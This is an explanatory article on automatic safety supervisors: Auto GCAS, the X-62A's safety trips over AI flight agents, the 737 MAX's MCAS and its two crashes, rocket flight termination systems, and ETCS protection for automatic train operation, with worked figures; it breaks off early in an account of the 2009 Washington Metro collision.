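A company that wants to certify a supervised neural network has few direct precedents, but automatic systems on aircraft and rockets have overruled pilots and flight computers for years. Four of them show how much the result depends on the details of the rules:

| System | What it monitors | What causes a trip | What it then does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
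| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | The predicted recovery path and a terrain map | The path is about to touch the terrain | Rolls wings level, pulls 5 g, returns control | The pilot, if conscious |
| Safety trips on the X-62A | Over 200 limits | The aircraft approaches any limit | Disconnects the AI agent and steadies the aircraft | A safety pilot |
| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, original version | One angle-of-attack sensor | A high reading with flaps up and autopilot off | Trims the nose down, repeatedly | The pilots, if they cut power to the trim motor |
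| Automatic flight termination on rockets | Position and predicted impact point | A broken flight rule, or too long without valid data | Destroys the rocket | The system itself |

Only the X-62A's supervisor was watching a learned component, but all four follow fixed rules.

### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) supervises a human pilot. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

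Engineers first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. A warning cannot help a pilot who has lost consciousness, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

The Air Force nearly abandoned an automatic system that worked by the early 1990s, halting the programme because of its data on such crashes. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed those data in 2003 and found that they listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical faults.

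The system works in five steps:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the computer finds the jet's position from GPS and inertial sensors and reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points.
3. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
4. As that path nears the profile, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds.
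5. If the pilot does not act, the computer rolls the jet to wings level, pulls 5 g and then returns control.

The trip condition is therefore a simulation of the fallback. Earlier systems used altitude, which is a poor guide to danger because the height a jet needs depends heavily on its dive angle. If a jet pulls n g with its wings level at a constant speed v, starting from a dive angle γ, it loses

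h = (v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it levels out. At 250 m/s (about 490 knots) and 5 g, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost (m) |
|---|---|
| 10° | 24 |
| 30° | 210 |
| 45° | 450 |
| 60° | 750 |

A supervisor that always triggered at a height of 200 m would act too late in a 45° dive, yet it would interrupt a pilot in a shallow dive who needs only 24 m to pull out. An aircraft that must roll upright first needs more height, another 217 m for each second of rolling in a 60° dive at this speed.

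The F-22 programme kept the recovery manoeuvres but replaced the terrain map with a preset altitude. That is simpler, but one altitude cannot suit both a valley and the mountain beside it.

### Why the rescue ranks last

Shapiro gives the three requirements of Auto GCAS in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
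2. Do not interfere. The pilot must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The order makes sense because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 600 jets each fly 250 hours a year, or 150,000 hours in total, and the system saves two or three pilots a year. One false recovery per 1,000 hours would then mean 150 a year, or about 60 for every pilot saved. Each false recovery would put a pilot through a sudden 5 g pull, perhaps with another jet a few metres away.

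Pilots can also turn the system off. If false recoveries led them to do so on half their flights, a system able to prevent 98% of these crashes would prevent only 49%. A more cautious system that could prevent 90% but always stayed on would save far more people, so giving rescue the lowest priority probably saves more lives than giving it the highest.

The designers did this by making the system act very late. The pilots' own limit was about 1.5 seconds, so Burns's team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so a pilot's failure to do so is evidence that the pilot is not going to act. The computer has no other way to measure this.

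The drawback is that the margin is small. In the 60° dive, 0.25 seconds is 54 m of height, so a 50 m error in the map or the jet's position would use up nearly all of that margin unless the calculation already allowed for such errors.

The pilot can assist Auto GCAS during a recovery. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot saved by the system pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g and recovered about 1,300 ft higher than the system would have alone.

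### The May 2016 save and the count since

A student pilot from an allied nation passed out in a turn over Arizona in 2016, on 5 May according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Shapiro reports that the student had less than four seconds to live when the jet began to recover. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and added to the computer's pull. His instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft. They later worked it out from the recording of the head-up display, which shows why a supervisor should log each time it trips.

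The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's total, also undated, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Its text describes the F-35's adoption of the system in June 2019 as a future event, so the total in 2026 is probably higher. In 2016, the Air Force predicted that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service.

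These totals count only successes. Without an official count of the crashes the system should have prevented but did not, nobody can use them to calculate its failure rate in service. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, so one in 50 would still happen on jets that have it.

The laboratory's test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By the usual formula, three divided by the number of trials, the failure rate is probably below about one in 560. This limit applies only to emergencies like those in the tests, but it is strong evidence by the standards of flight testing.

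A crash off Taiwan shows how a single computer fault could both endanger an aircraft and disable Auto GCAS. In January 2026 an F-16V without Auto GCAS disappeared over the sea during training, and many people blamed the system's absence. The air force later said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, had already warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

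The case for installing Auto GCAS is still strong. NOWnews also reports that a month earlier another Taiwanese F-16V pilot passed out, and his jet fell from 20,000 ft to 6,000 ft before radio calls from his wingman woke him. Taiwan planned to start upgrading its jets in July 2026 and finish in 2028. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

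Auto GCAS accounts only for terrain. A related system, Auto ACAS, prevents collisions between aircraft during training. The jets exchange data by radio and coordinate a recovery using a set of nine manoeuvres, because pulling up may be the wrong response to another aircraft. Engineers then had to combine the two systems so that neither would steer a jet into the danger the other is meant to prevent.

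### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades. A test pilot can use it to try a design that would otherwise be dangerous to fly, because it disconnects the experimental controls if the flight goes wrong.

According to The Air Current, this protection system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a safety trip disengages the experimental control system, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, about two decades before anyone used it to supervise a neural network. When the Air Force upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models, it left the trips unchanged.

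According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022), the experimental software runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer and never replaces it. Either the aircraft or the safety pilot can disengage the software, so the learned agent has the least authority.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly improve. This is expected of a supervisor that trips before the limit, because the aircraft keeps moving towards the limit for a moment while the fallback takes effect. The safety pilot has to resist grabbing the controls during that time.

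Gray also said the school had rated every AI flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight, although he called the agents "completely unproven robots". The rating depends on the trained pilots aboard and the test range below as well as on the trips, so it would not automatically apply to an uncrewed jet with the same software.

### Changing the agent between flights

The main practical benefit of the automatic shutoffs was faster testing. Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. Some agents fought a simulated opponent at long range, and others dogfought simulated aircraft that AI also controlled. Engineers could switch from one team's agents to the other's in minutes.

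An official from one of the programmes told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours without raising airworthiness problems. This was possible because the trips had not changed, so the engineers did not have to verify them again.

The largest test of this approach was the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In less than a year, the team went from installing the first agents to flying a dogfight between an AI-controlled F-16 and one flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

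The team worked up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the jets came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 ft in about 1.1 seconds. The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

The absence of manual disengagements is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if all 21 flights involved dogfights, that record is compatible with a disengagement rate as high as 13% per flight. The agents also changed between flights, so the record does not describe any single agent. Kohler's figure covers only the pilots' switch, not automatic trips. The number of automatic trips would show how often the agents approached a limit and the supervisor had to intervene, but the Air Force's announcement does not include it.

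Trips on quantities such as g-load protect the aircraft from its own manoeuvres, but they don't detect an opponent on a collision course. At the closest distances in a dogfight, the pilots had about a second to react and could have done little to prevent a collision, so safety probably depended heavily on planning and on the rules built into the agents.

### Missile evasion and intercepts

In late 2025, during a project called Have Remy, the X-62A received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and its AI flew an evasive manoeuvre without any action from the pilot, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Students at the test pilot school flew the AI agents through more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) states that training had used billions of simulated missions and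 that engineers could develop and test updates in hours.

The team also tried algorithms that monitor whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. Such a monitor could warn of trouble early, but unlike a limit on g-load, it depends on the simulator for its baseline of normal behavior.

Missile evasion also creates a problem for the fallback. Lockheed Martin describes the manoeuvres as being at the limits of the X-62A's flight envelope, where a safety trip is most likely. Steadying the aircraft and handing it to a pilot is the right response to a trip on a test range, but steady flight could get the pilot killed if a real missile were approaching. A combat version would need wider limits, a fallback that keeps evading, or a rule for weighing damage to the aircraft against the threat from the missile.

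In April 2026 the X-62 VISTA moved from simulated data to a live sensor. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that AI agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept a real airborne target. A parallel programme tested an outside supplier's agent and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which probably describes the same infrared tests, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

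A live sensor introduces the risk that the agent will misjudge where the target is. The safety trips can still prevent a resulting manoeuvre from overstressing the jet, but limits on the aircraft's motion cannot verify that it is chasing the right target.

Engineers have also tested new supervisors on the X-62A, with the aircraft's original safety trips as a backup in case one fails. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes one of these supervisors, a blending system called Guardrails, which flew with a human pilot as the primary controller.

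### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) illustrates the danger of giving a simple rule-based system too much authority and too little information. It contained no learned component. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's engines, which are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, made the nose easier to pull up at a high angle of attack. Certification rules require the force needed to pull the nose up to keep increasing as the aircraft nears a stall.

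MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version followed these rules:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Flaps up, autopilot off, angle of attack above a threshold | Move the stabiliser nose down by up to 2.5° at low speed |
| Pilot presses the trim switch on the control wheel | Stop |
| Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, angle of attack still reads high | Start again, with a new allowance of up to 2.5° |
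| Pilot turns off the stabiliser's electric trim | No further movement |

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds. The total movement had no limit, because MCAS could make another full movement after the pilots tried to correct the aircraft. If the pilots let each movement finish and then trimmed back 1.5°, the stabiliser would end each round 1° further nose down, and four rounds would move it by 4°. Pulling back on the control column stops other automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

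The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could not detect the error, even though the correct reading was available from the other sensor.

### Two accidents with one pattern

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report of October 2019 that the left sensor read about 21° too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived.

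The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew turned off the electric trim and landed safely. Pilots could therefore stop MCAS, but Boeing had not described the system in the flight manuals, and the next crew had to diagnose the problem amid many other warnings. The faulty sensor also caused those warnings, which included a false stall warning and disagreements between the airspeed and altitude displays.

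On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left sensor suddenly read about 75° while the right one read about 15°. This crew knew about MCAS from the first accident and turned off the electric trim. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the nose down again.

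Ethiopia's investigators concluded in December 2022 that repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS were the most probable cause of the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report gave too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft. The two bodies also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the US board thought that an impact, probably with a bird, had broken it. Whichever body was right on these points, the design was flawed because a single failed sensor could trigger nose-down inputs that the pilots might be unable to overcome.

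Boeing had considered an unwanted activation in its safety assessment. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement within seconds and treat it like any other trim runaway, so it rated the hazard too low to require a second sensor. The US board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the failed sensor that would cause it, so the test pilots never faced the false warnings that came with the real fault. A fault injection test that started at the sensor would have revealed these warnings.

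In the terms used for other supervisors, MCAS had a trip condition that depended on one sensor, no latch after a disputed trip, and only a temporary human override. Its software did what its designers had specified, so proving that it met its requirements would not have prevented either accident.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed the rules:

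- MCAS compares both sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5° it stays off for the rest of the flight.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling on the column.

Requiring both inputs to agree, as in any two-out-of-two vote, makes false activations much rarer and missed ones more common. Missed activations are acceptable here because a trained crew can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

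### Automatic flight termination on rockets

A rocket that leaves its course can carry hundreds of tonnes of propellant towards a town within minutes. Because it can't stop or hover, and an uncrewed one has nobody on board, the accepted safe state is destruction. A flight termination system splits the tanks with explosive charges, or shuts down the engines, so that the vehicle stops accelerating and the pieces fall in an area cleared of people.

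For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched radar and telemetry and decided whether to send the destruct command by radio. An automatic system moves that decision onto the rocket. SpaceX first used one as the primary system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

The central quantity is the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust ended now. Ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h with horizontal speed v_x and upward speed v_z would land at a distance of

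v_x [v_z + √(v_z² + 2gh)]/g.

For a rocket at a height of 30 km, moving at 1,000 m/s horizontally and 500 m/s upward, the predicted impact point is about 144 km away. If the engines add 20 m/s of horizontal speed in the next second, that point moves about 2.9 km. It would move nearly 30 km in the ten seconds a safety officer might take to understand the situation and act, so a safety officer needs much wider margins than a computer.

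Engineers load the rules before launch. Typical rules order destruction in these cases:

- The rocket leaves a permitted corridor.
- The impact point crosses a line that protects a populated area.
- The rocket fails to pass through a "gate", a line it should cross if it is flying normally.
- Valid position data have been missing for longer than the rocket would need to become dangerous.

The last rule trips the system when expected signals stop, much as missing heartbeats do on the fenced drone. Unlike the drone's trip, this one is irreversible, so the system also needs protection against acting at the wrong time. Interlocks keep the charges from firing while people are working near the rocket, and the system disables itself once the vehicle can no longer threaten anyone.

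The termination system has its own navigation sensors, power and processors, so an error in the guidance system's position estimate cannot blind it.

The Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules, known as Part 450, base the required reliability on the danger. If a rocket's failure could cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, its destruct system must have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Showing this through testing alone would take about 3,000 destruct commands without a failure. Operators instead combine design analysis with component tests.

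They also duplicate the equipment. If either of two independent units can destroy the rocket and each works 97% of the time, the probability that both fail is 0.03², or 0.0009, which just meets the target. But if 5% of each unit's failures have a cause that also disables the other, that probability rises to about 0.0023 and the pair misses the target.

A nuisance trip always ends the mission. In May 2017, safety officers destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket about four minutes into its flight because they had lost its tracking data. Rocket Lab traced the loss to a setting in a contractor's ground equipment. The rocket was flying normally, but the officers could not know that, and ending the flight was the right decision on the data they had. An onboard system would not have depended on the radio link to the ground.

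### When the rocket did not break up

During the first full Starship test, on 20 April 2023, several engines failed as the rocket climbed, and it lost control and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The automatic system issued the destruct command. SpaceX reported that the charges fired as expected, but the vehicle did not break up until after "an unexpected delay", which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put at about 40 seconds.

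The monitor and the command worked, but the charges did not open the tanks enough to destroy such a large rocket at once. At the earlier example's 2.9 km per second, an impact point would travel about 116 km in 40 seconds. Starship was tumbling, so its thrust did not move the impact point steadily in one direction, and the debris hurt nobody. On a rocket still accelerating towards land, the same delay could have made a correct command to destroy it useless.

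The delay budget for a termination system has to cover the time until the vehicle has broken up. Breakup is difficult to test on the ground because the strength of the charges on a real vehicle in flight is hard to reproduce there. After Starship's first test flight, SpaceX strengthened and requalified the termination system, and the Federal Aviation Administration closed its investigation in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions. On the second test that November, a fire cut communication between the upper stage's flight computers, and its engines shut down. The termination system detected a rule violation and destroyed the stage.

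Even a prompt break-up only moves the danger to where the debris falls. In January 2025, the upper stage of SpaceX's Starship broke up on the rocket's seventh test flight. Pieces fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert or wait. SpaceX concluded that the termination system had triggered automatically after contact with the vehicle was lost, and had worked as expected.

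## Railways

Railways are the simplest setting for a supervisor because a train, unlike a rocket, can stop, and a stopped train is usually safe. A train also runs along a single line, so the supervisor only has to predict a speed and a distance. A train may move only on a stretch of track that the signalling system has explicitly granted it, called a movement authority, and it must stop before the end of that stretch.

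Stopping a train can cause harm. A burning train should leave a tunnel before it stops, and passengers stuck for hours may climb out onto the track. But these cases are rare enough that engineers treat braking as the right response to almost every fault.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the standard supervisor on new European main lines. Trackside equipment sends each train its movement authority, speed limits and gradients. At level 1 these arrive mainly through balises, which are transponders fixed between the rails. At level 2 a control-centre computer called the radio block centre sends them by radio. A computer on the train compares them with the train's measured speed and position, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake when needed.

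### ETCS as a published state machine

SUBSET-026, the public specification of ETCS, has a chapter on modes and transitions. It lists the permitted changes of mode, the conditions for each, and which change takes priority if several conditions hold at once. Suppliers in different countries build to the same list. ETCS now has almost twenty modes, but four of them show how it handles an overrun:

- In full supervision, the on-board computer has a movement authority and a description of the track ahead, and it monitors speed and distance against both.
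- In trip, the computer holds the emergency brake on, and the driver has no responsibility for the train's movement.
- In post trip, the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. The computer releases the emergency brake but allows only a short reverse movement.
- In isolation, the equipment is physically cut off from the brakes.

A simplified extract for levels 1 and 2 looks like this:

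| Current mode | Condition | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Train passes the end of its authority | Trip |
| Trip | Train has stopped and driver acknowledges | Post trip |
| Post trip | Driver selects "start" and radio block centre grants a full authority | Full supervision |
| Post trip | Driver selects "start" and accepts responsibility for the track ahead | Staff responsible |
| Any of these | Equipment detects a serious fault in itself | System failure, with the emergency brake on |
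| Any of these | Driver isolates the equipment | Isolation |

The word "trip" has a narrower meaning in ETCS than elsewhere in engineering. Emergency braking for speeding alone need not be a trip, because the computer can apply the brake without leaving full supervision mode.

### One overrun, step by step

ETCS normally brakes a train before it reaches the end of its authority. But the on-board computer knows the train's position only approximately, and a supervisor that allowed for the largest possible error could stop the train well short of its signal or platform. Many locations therefore have a release speed, at which a train may slowly approach the end of its authority without a braking curve to stop it, so a driver who misjudges the approach can overrun.

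Suppose that the release speed is 20 km/h, the brakes take one second to act, and the train then slows at 0.8 m/s². The sequence below follows ERA's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*, a chapter of the driver's handbook from the European Union's rail agency:

1. The front of the train passes the limit. The computer changes to trip mode and commands the emergency brake, and the train stops about 25 m further on.
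2. The screen shows the trip symbol and the reason for the trip. The driver must assume that the situation is dangerous.
3. Once the train is stationary, a second symbol flashes. The driver acknowledges it, the mode changes to post trip, and the emergency brake releases.
4. If the train is in the way of another, the driver may reverse it. The country's infrastructure manager sets the maximum distance, and the computer brakes again if the train exceeds it.
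5. The driver reports to the signaller and may continue forwards only after receiving a formal instruction.
6. The driver selects "start". The button works only if the train is stationary in post trip mode at level 1 or 2, its stored data are valid, a communication session exists, and no emergency stop order is pending.
7. At level 2 the radio block centre then decides how much to allow. It can grant full supervision, or offer a restricted mode such as "on sight" or "staff responsible". In staff responsible mode the driver has to check that the line is clear, below a speed ceiling of 40 km/h unless the country has set another.

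This design deals with the problem of resetting out of habit, which could send the fenced drone back into danger. Pressing the flashing symbol shows only that the driver knows about the trip, and someone else must give permission to go forwards. Closing the driver's desk does not clear trip mode.

The signaller's instruction is a weaker part of the latch because none of the conditions on the start button checks that the signaller has given it. At level 2 the radio block centre still has to respond, but at level 1 only the rule book prevents a driver from skipping the call, selecting "start" and proceeding in staff responsible mode.

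### From indication to emergency brake

ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) compares the emergency brake to a parachute. An older system that reacts only when a train passes a red signal brakes too late, like a parachute that opens too close to the ground. ETCS instead calculates, several times a second, how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now.

It makes this calculation from the stopping-distance formula, with worst-case assumptions about errors in the measured speed and about any acceleration before the brakes take hold. The deceleration it relies on varies with the train's speed v and its position d on the track:

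A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d).

The first term is the deceleration the emergency brake is guaranteed to provide. The second is the effect of the slope, which is negative downhill.

The computer then works backwards from the emergency limit and places several earlier limits in front of it. For a train approaching a stop at 160 km/h on level track, with a guaranteed deceleration of 0.8 m/s² and illustrative delays, they could fall as follows:

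| Limit | What happens there | Distance before the stop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Screen tells the driver to start braking | 2,120 |
| Permitted speed | Train is now too fast, and the display changes | 1,720 |
| Warning | An alarm sounds | 1,630 |
| Service brake intervention | Computer applies the normal brake fully | 1,550 |
| Emergency brake intervention | Computer applies the emergency brake | 1,370 |

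The driver has 17 seconds between the indication and the emergency brake. A driver who responds promptly will never notice the later limits. The service brake limit is optional, but railways use it because frequent emergency braking can damage the train and the track.

A 1% downhill slope reduces braking deceleration by about 0.1 m/s². In the example, this increases the braking distance from 1,235 m to 1,411 m and moves every limit back by 176 m.

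The guaranteed deceleration is harder to establish than the slope because brake pads and cylinders vary and parts fail. Engineers multiply the train's nominal deceleration by a correction factor for dry rails, which they can calculate by simulating thousands of trains with randomly varying brakes. The factor depends on how confident the railway wants to be that a single emergency stop will achieve at least the guaranteed deceleration. A nominal 1.0 m/s² with a factor of 0.8 gives the 0.8 m/s² in the table. If the railway demanded more confidence and the factor fell to 0.7, the braking distance would grow by 176 m, the same increase as on the slope.

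Braking on wet rails is still very hard to model, according to ERA, so a second factor comes from field tests of the system that keeps the wheels from sliding.

These margins reduce capacity, because trains with longer braking distances have to run further apart. They also cause nuisance interventions. Specialists in automatic driving at the Czech signalling supplier AŽD asked what would happen to a train that was already braking gently and would stop 30 m short of its limit. AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves* reports that ETCS could still intervene, and attributes this to two unnecessarily strict assumptions in the calculation. Software that brakes smoothly and precisely would trigger such interventions more often than a cautious human driver.

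### Who holds the brake when software drives

Automatic train operation (ATO) is software that takes over some or all of the driver's tasks, such as regulating speed, stopping accurately and working the doors (ERA, 2024). In the version now part of the ETCS specifications, a driver stays in the cab. ATO controls the traction and brakes in place of the driver, while ETCS still gives full protection against overspeed and overrun (ERA, *Automatic driving mode*, 2023).

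ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)* sets out who can do what:

| | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Apply power and the service brake | Command the emergency brake, or begin driving without the driver's consent |
| ETCS | Command the emergency brake and disengage the software | Choose how to keep to the timetable |
| Driver | Engage the software, disengage it, and brake at any time | Apply power while the software drives |

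If the driver brakes, the software disengages, but if the driver pushes the lever towards more power, the train ignores the command and sounds a warning. Any brake command from ETCS or the passenger alarm also disengages the software. This asymmetry is deliberate, because a mistaken command to stop causes a delay, whereas a mistaken command to accelerate could cause an accident.

ETCS also gives permission, as other supervisors do. It sends the train a signal indicating whether automatic driving mode is active, and the train uses that signal to enable the software's commands. If the ETCS equipment leaves its automatic driving and full supervision modes, for example because the driver isolates it, the software can no longer drive. The software therefore cannot drive the train while ETCS protection is cut off.

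ETCS sends the software the emergency brake limit, and the software plans the train's speed to stay clear of it. As the train slows for a target, ETCS then omits the overspeed warnings and the service brake intervention that would otherwise come before that limit. Warnings meant for a human would be useless to software, but without the service brake intervention, the emergency brake is the next protection if the software drives too fast.

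### A learned driver in the same seat

Current driving software calculates a speed profile from the timetable and the track. A neural network, perhaps one that has learned to save energy by coasting, could replace this software, and the protection against overspeed and overrun would still work. If the neural network commanded full power towards a red signal, the on-board computer would still apply the emergency brake in time, because its calculation does not depend on why the train is going too fast. Railways already have the supervisor, the fallback and the approval process for both.

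ERA's rules don't fit perfectly, because they assume that the driving software is conventional. When the software loses a condition that it needs for driving, it gives the driver five seconds to take over. During that time it follows its last planned profile without applying power. If the driver doesn't respond, it applies the full service brake, by which time a train at 160 km/h has travelled 222 m. The driving software carries out this handover itself, so if a neural network replaces it, the handover should move to a separate conventional program. ETCS would still intervene if the train approached a limit dangerously during the five seconds.

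The software also re-engages automatically if the missing condition returns within those five seconds. This is convenient when a signal flickers, but a supervisor that worked this way would let a neural network resume control without a manual reset. A designer would probably want to require the driver's consent before each re-engagement.

A learned driver might also reach the emergency brake limit more often. Restoring the service brake limit in automatic mode would make these interventions gentler. ETCS supervises only some of what a driver does. It will not stop software from jerking a long freight train until a coupling breaks, and a separate interlock is needed to prevent software from opening the doors on the wrong side.

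In *ATO over ETCS*, Bon, Collart-Dutilleul and Bougacha (2022) analysed the rules for automatic operation with a driver on freight trains, and identified clarifications the rules would need before an autonomous driving module could fit into them.

### People and objects on the track

ETCS relies on data about trains, signals, speed limits and gradients that people enter or trackside equipment reports. It can't detect a child on the line, a car stuck on a level crossing or a fallen tree. Under ERA's rules for automatic driving, the driver has to check for obstacles before starting the software. Many driverless metros avoid the problem with fences, tunnels and platform doors, but an entire national network can't be fenced off.

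A driverless train on an open line needs to detect obstacles itself, using a learned component to recognise them in camera images. If that component fails to recognise a person, the European Train Control System (ETCS) has no independent measurement that would trigger the emergency brake.

Even perfect recognition would not prevent every collision. Suppose the system detects a person at 300 m, the brakes take three seconds in total to act, and the train then slows at 0.8 m/s². The train can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 70 km/h or less. At 160 km/h, it would still be doing about 150 km/h when it reached the person. A human driver faces the same limit. On fast lines, an obstacle detector can often only sound the horn, reduce the damage and warn other trains. A reasonable target may be to do at least as well as an attentive driver, but the railway then has to measure how well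 drivers do.

Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, is preparing demonstrations of this kind. Its *D39.3* (2025), a set of demonstrator specifications, lists perception, ATO technology and remote driving as separate items. If the finished trains keep this separation, engineers could change the perception system without touching the protection system, which would help with assurance. The partnership's *D5.3* (2025) reviews specifications for driverless trains. Railway companies, infrastructure managers and suppliers began by trying to agree on basic operating principles, including who is responsible for what and how a train switches between remote and automatic driving. A remote operator can take over after the train has stopped for something it doesn't recognise. In Germany, the safe.trAIn research project, led by Siemens, has worked on the safety argument for using AI in driverless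 regional trains.

Any such argument will probably rest on several kinds of sensor, but a single cause can make them all fail, as it can with redundant supervisors. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in 100, and a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the radar, such as heavy snow, the pair misses about one person in 900. If their failures were independent, it would miss one in 10,000. Trials would therefore have to include a lot of bad weather, and railways might have to limit train speeds in conditions the trials did not cover.

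Nuisance stops would also limit the design. If the detector checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in a million, it would stop each train about every 28 hours. With 100 trains running at once, one would stop needlessly every 17 minutes and hold up the trains behind it. The detector can wait for the same result from several images, but a train at 160 km/h travels 44 m in each second of waiting.

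### What one failure in a billion hours covers

The European standard for railway signalling, EN 50129, uses the same four safety integrity levels as IEC 61508. UNISIG, the industry group that drafts the ETCS specifications, sets out the detailed safety requirements in *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023). For the on-board equipment, ERA gives a tolerable hazard rate of 10^-9 per hour, the strict end of the highest level, SIL 4. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

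ERA warns against overinterpreting this figure. It covers only failures of the on-board equipment to command the brakes when the information it has received requires it, not failures of the brakes themselves. If a train needs an emergency stop once every 1,000 hours, and one stop in 100,000 is weaker than the guaranteed value, weak stops occur at a rate of 10^-8 per hour, ten times the permitted failure rate of the on-board equipment. Most would do no harm, because the train would stop within the remaining margin.

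The figure also leaves out false inputs and protection that somebody has switched off. Official investigations of two accidents and a near miss show what can happen in such cases.

### Washington, 2009: the train that disappeared

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

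The Metro detected its trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails of a section of track to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the receiver loses it and the system treats the section as occupied. This design is normally safe because the signal also disappears if a rail breaks or the transmitter loses power, and the system then keeps trains out of the section even though it may be empty.

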